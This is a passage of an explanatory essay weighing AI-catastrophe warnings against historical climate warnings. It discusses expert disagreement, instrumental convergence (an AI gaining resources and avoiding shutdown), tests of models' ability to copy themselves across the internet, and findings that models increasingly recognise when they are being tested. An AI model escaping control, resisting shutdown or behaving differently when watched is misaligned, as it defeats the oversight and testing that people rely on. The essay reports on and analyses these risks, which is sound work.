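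Other groups disagree even more. In the 2022 tournament, the AI specialists put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 per cent and the superforecasters put it at 0.38 per cent, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap. Individual experts aren't consistent either. The Newell Street blogger gives Hinton's estimate as 50 per cent, while Miron gives it as 10 to 20 per cent within thirty years. By comparison, the top of the Charney panel's range for warming was only three times the bottom.

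Experts agree more widely that the danger deserves attention. In a survey of 111 AI experts that Severin Field published in 2025, 78 per cent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. Only 21 per cent had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that an AI with almost any goal would find it useful to gain resources and avoid being switched off. This is one of the main arguments for expecting an AI takeover, so many of the experts who doubt the danger, and many who worry about it, may never have considered it.

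Researchers have measured much about AI, but not the catastrophe itself. Britain's AI Security Institute tests whether models have the skills they would need to copy themselves across the internet. It reported in December 2025 that success on these tests had risen from 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. The tests were simplified, and the institute thought models could not yet complete all the steps undetected in the real world.

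The International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under Bengio's direction, reached a similar conclusion in February 2026. It judged that existing systems couldn't escape human control but were getting better at the relevant skills, such as working for long periods without help. It also found that models more often recognised when they were being tested, so a good test result may be weaker evidence of how a model behaves in ordinary use. AI has advanced quickly since then, and the judgement about existing systems may already be out of date.

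Scientists in the 1970s had measured the cooling but didn't know its cause, whereas AI researchers can see the supposed cause growing but have no settled theory of whether it leads to disaster. Like the warnings about AI, the ozone warning of 1974 came before anyone had observed the harm, but chemists could check each reaction in a laboratory. Nobody can yet examine a design for a superhuman system and calculate what goals it will have. This is the sceptics' strongest point, although the same ignorance makes it hard to be confident that such a system would be safe.

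Warnings about AI usually come with much shorter time scales than those about ice ages. Hubinger spoke of ten years, so readers will be able to check whether he was too pessimistic. But time scales change as people repeat them. Issues & Insights quotes Coxon as writing that AI could kill everyone "by the end of the decade", while Huxiu's translation has "by the end of the century". Issues & Insights also shortened his sentence for its opening, turning his statement that the people building AI believed it could kill us into a statement that it can.

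Most of the warnings are also conditional. In 2023 Yudkowsky wrote about the likely result of "building a superhumanly smart AI", and Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, told the Associated Press that nobody was giving such warnings about the ChatGPT of the time. The lack of a catastrophe since then is therefore weak evidence against the warnings. Rasool and Schneider's forecast depended on an increase in haze, which governments were already starting to clean up for other reasons. AI companies are spending enormous sums to build the kind of system the warnings are about, so this condition is much more likely to be met.

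People disagree about how soon that might be. The Newell Street blogger, who takes the danger seriously, gives a 60 per cent chance that in ten years AI will still be worse than people at a meaningful share of mental work. He also notes that no two people seem to define human-level AI the same way. Unless forecasters say beforehand which abilities would meet their condition, they can always claim that the dangerous system hasn't been built yet.
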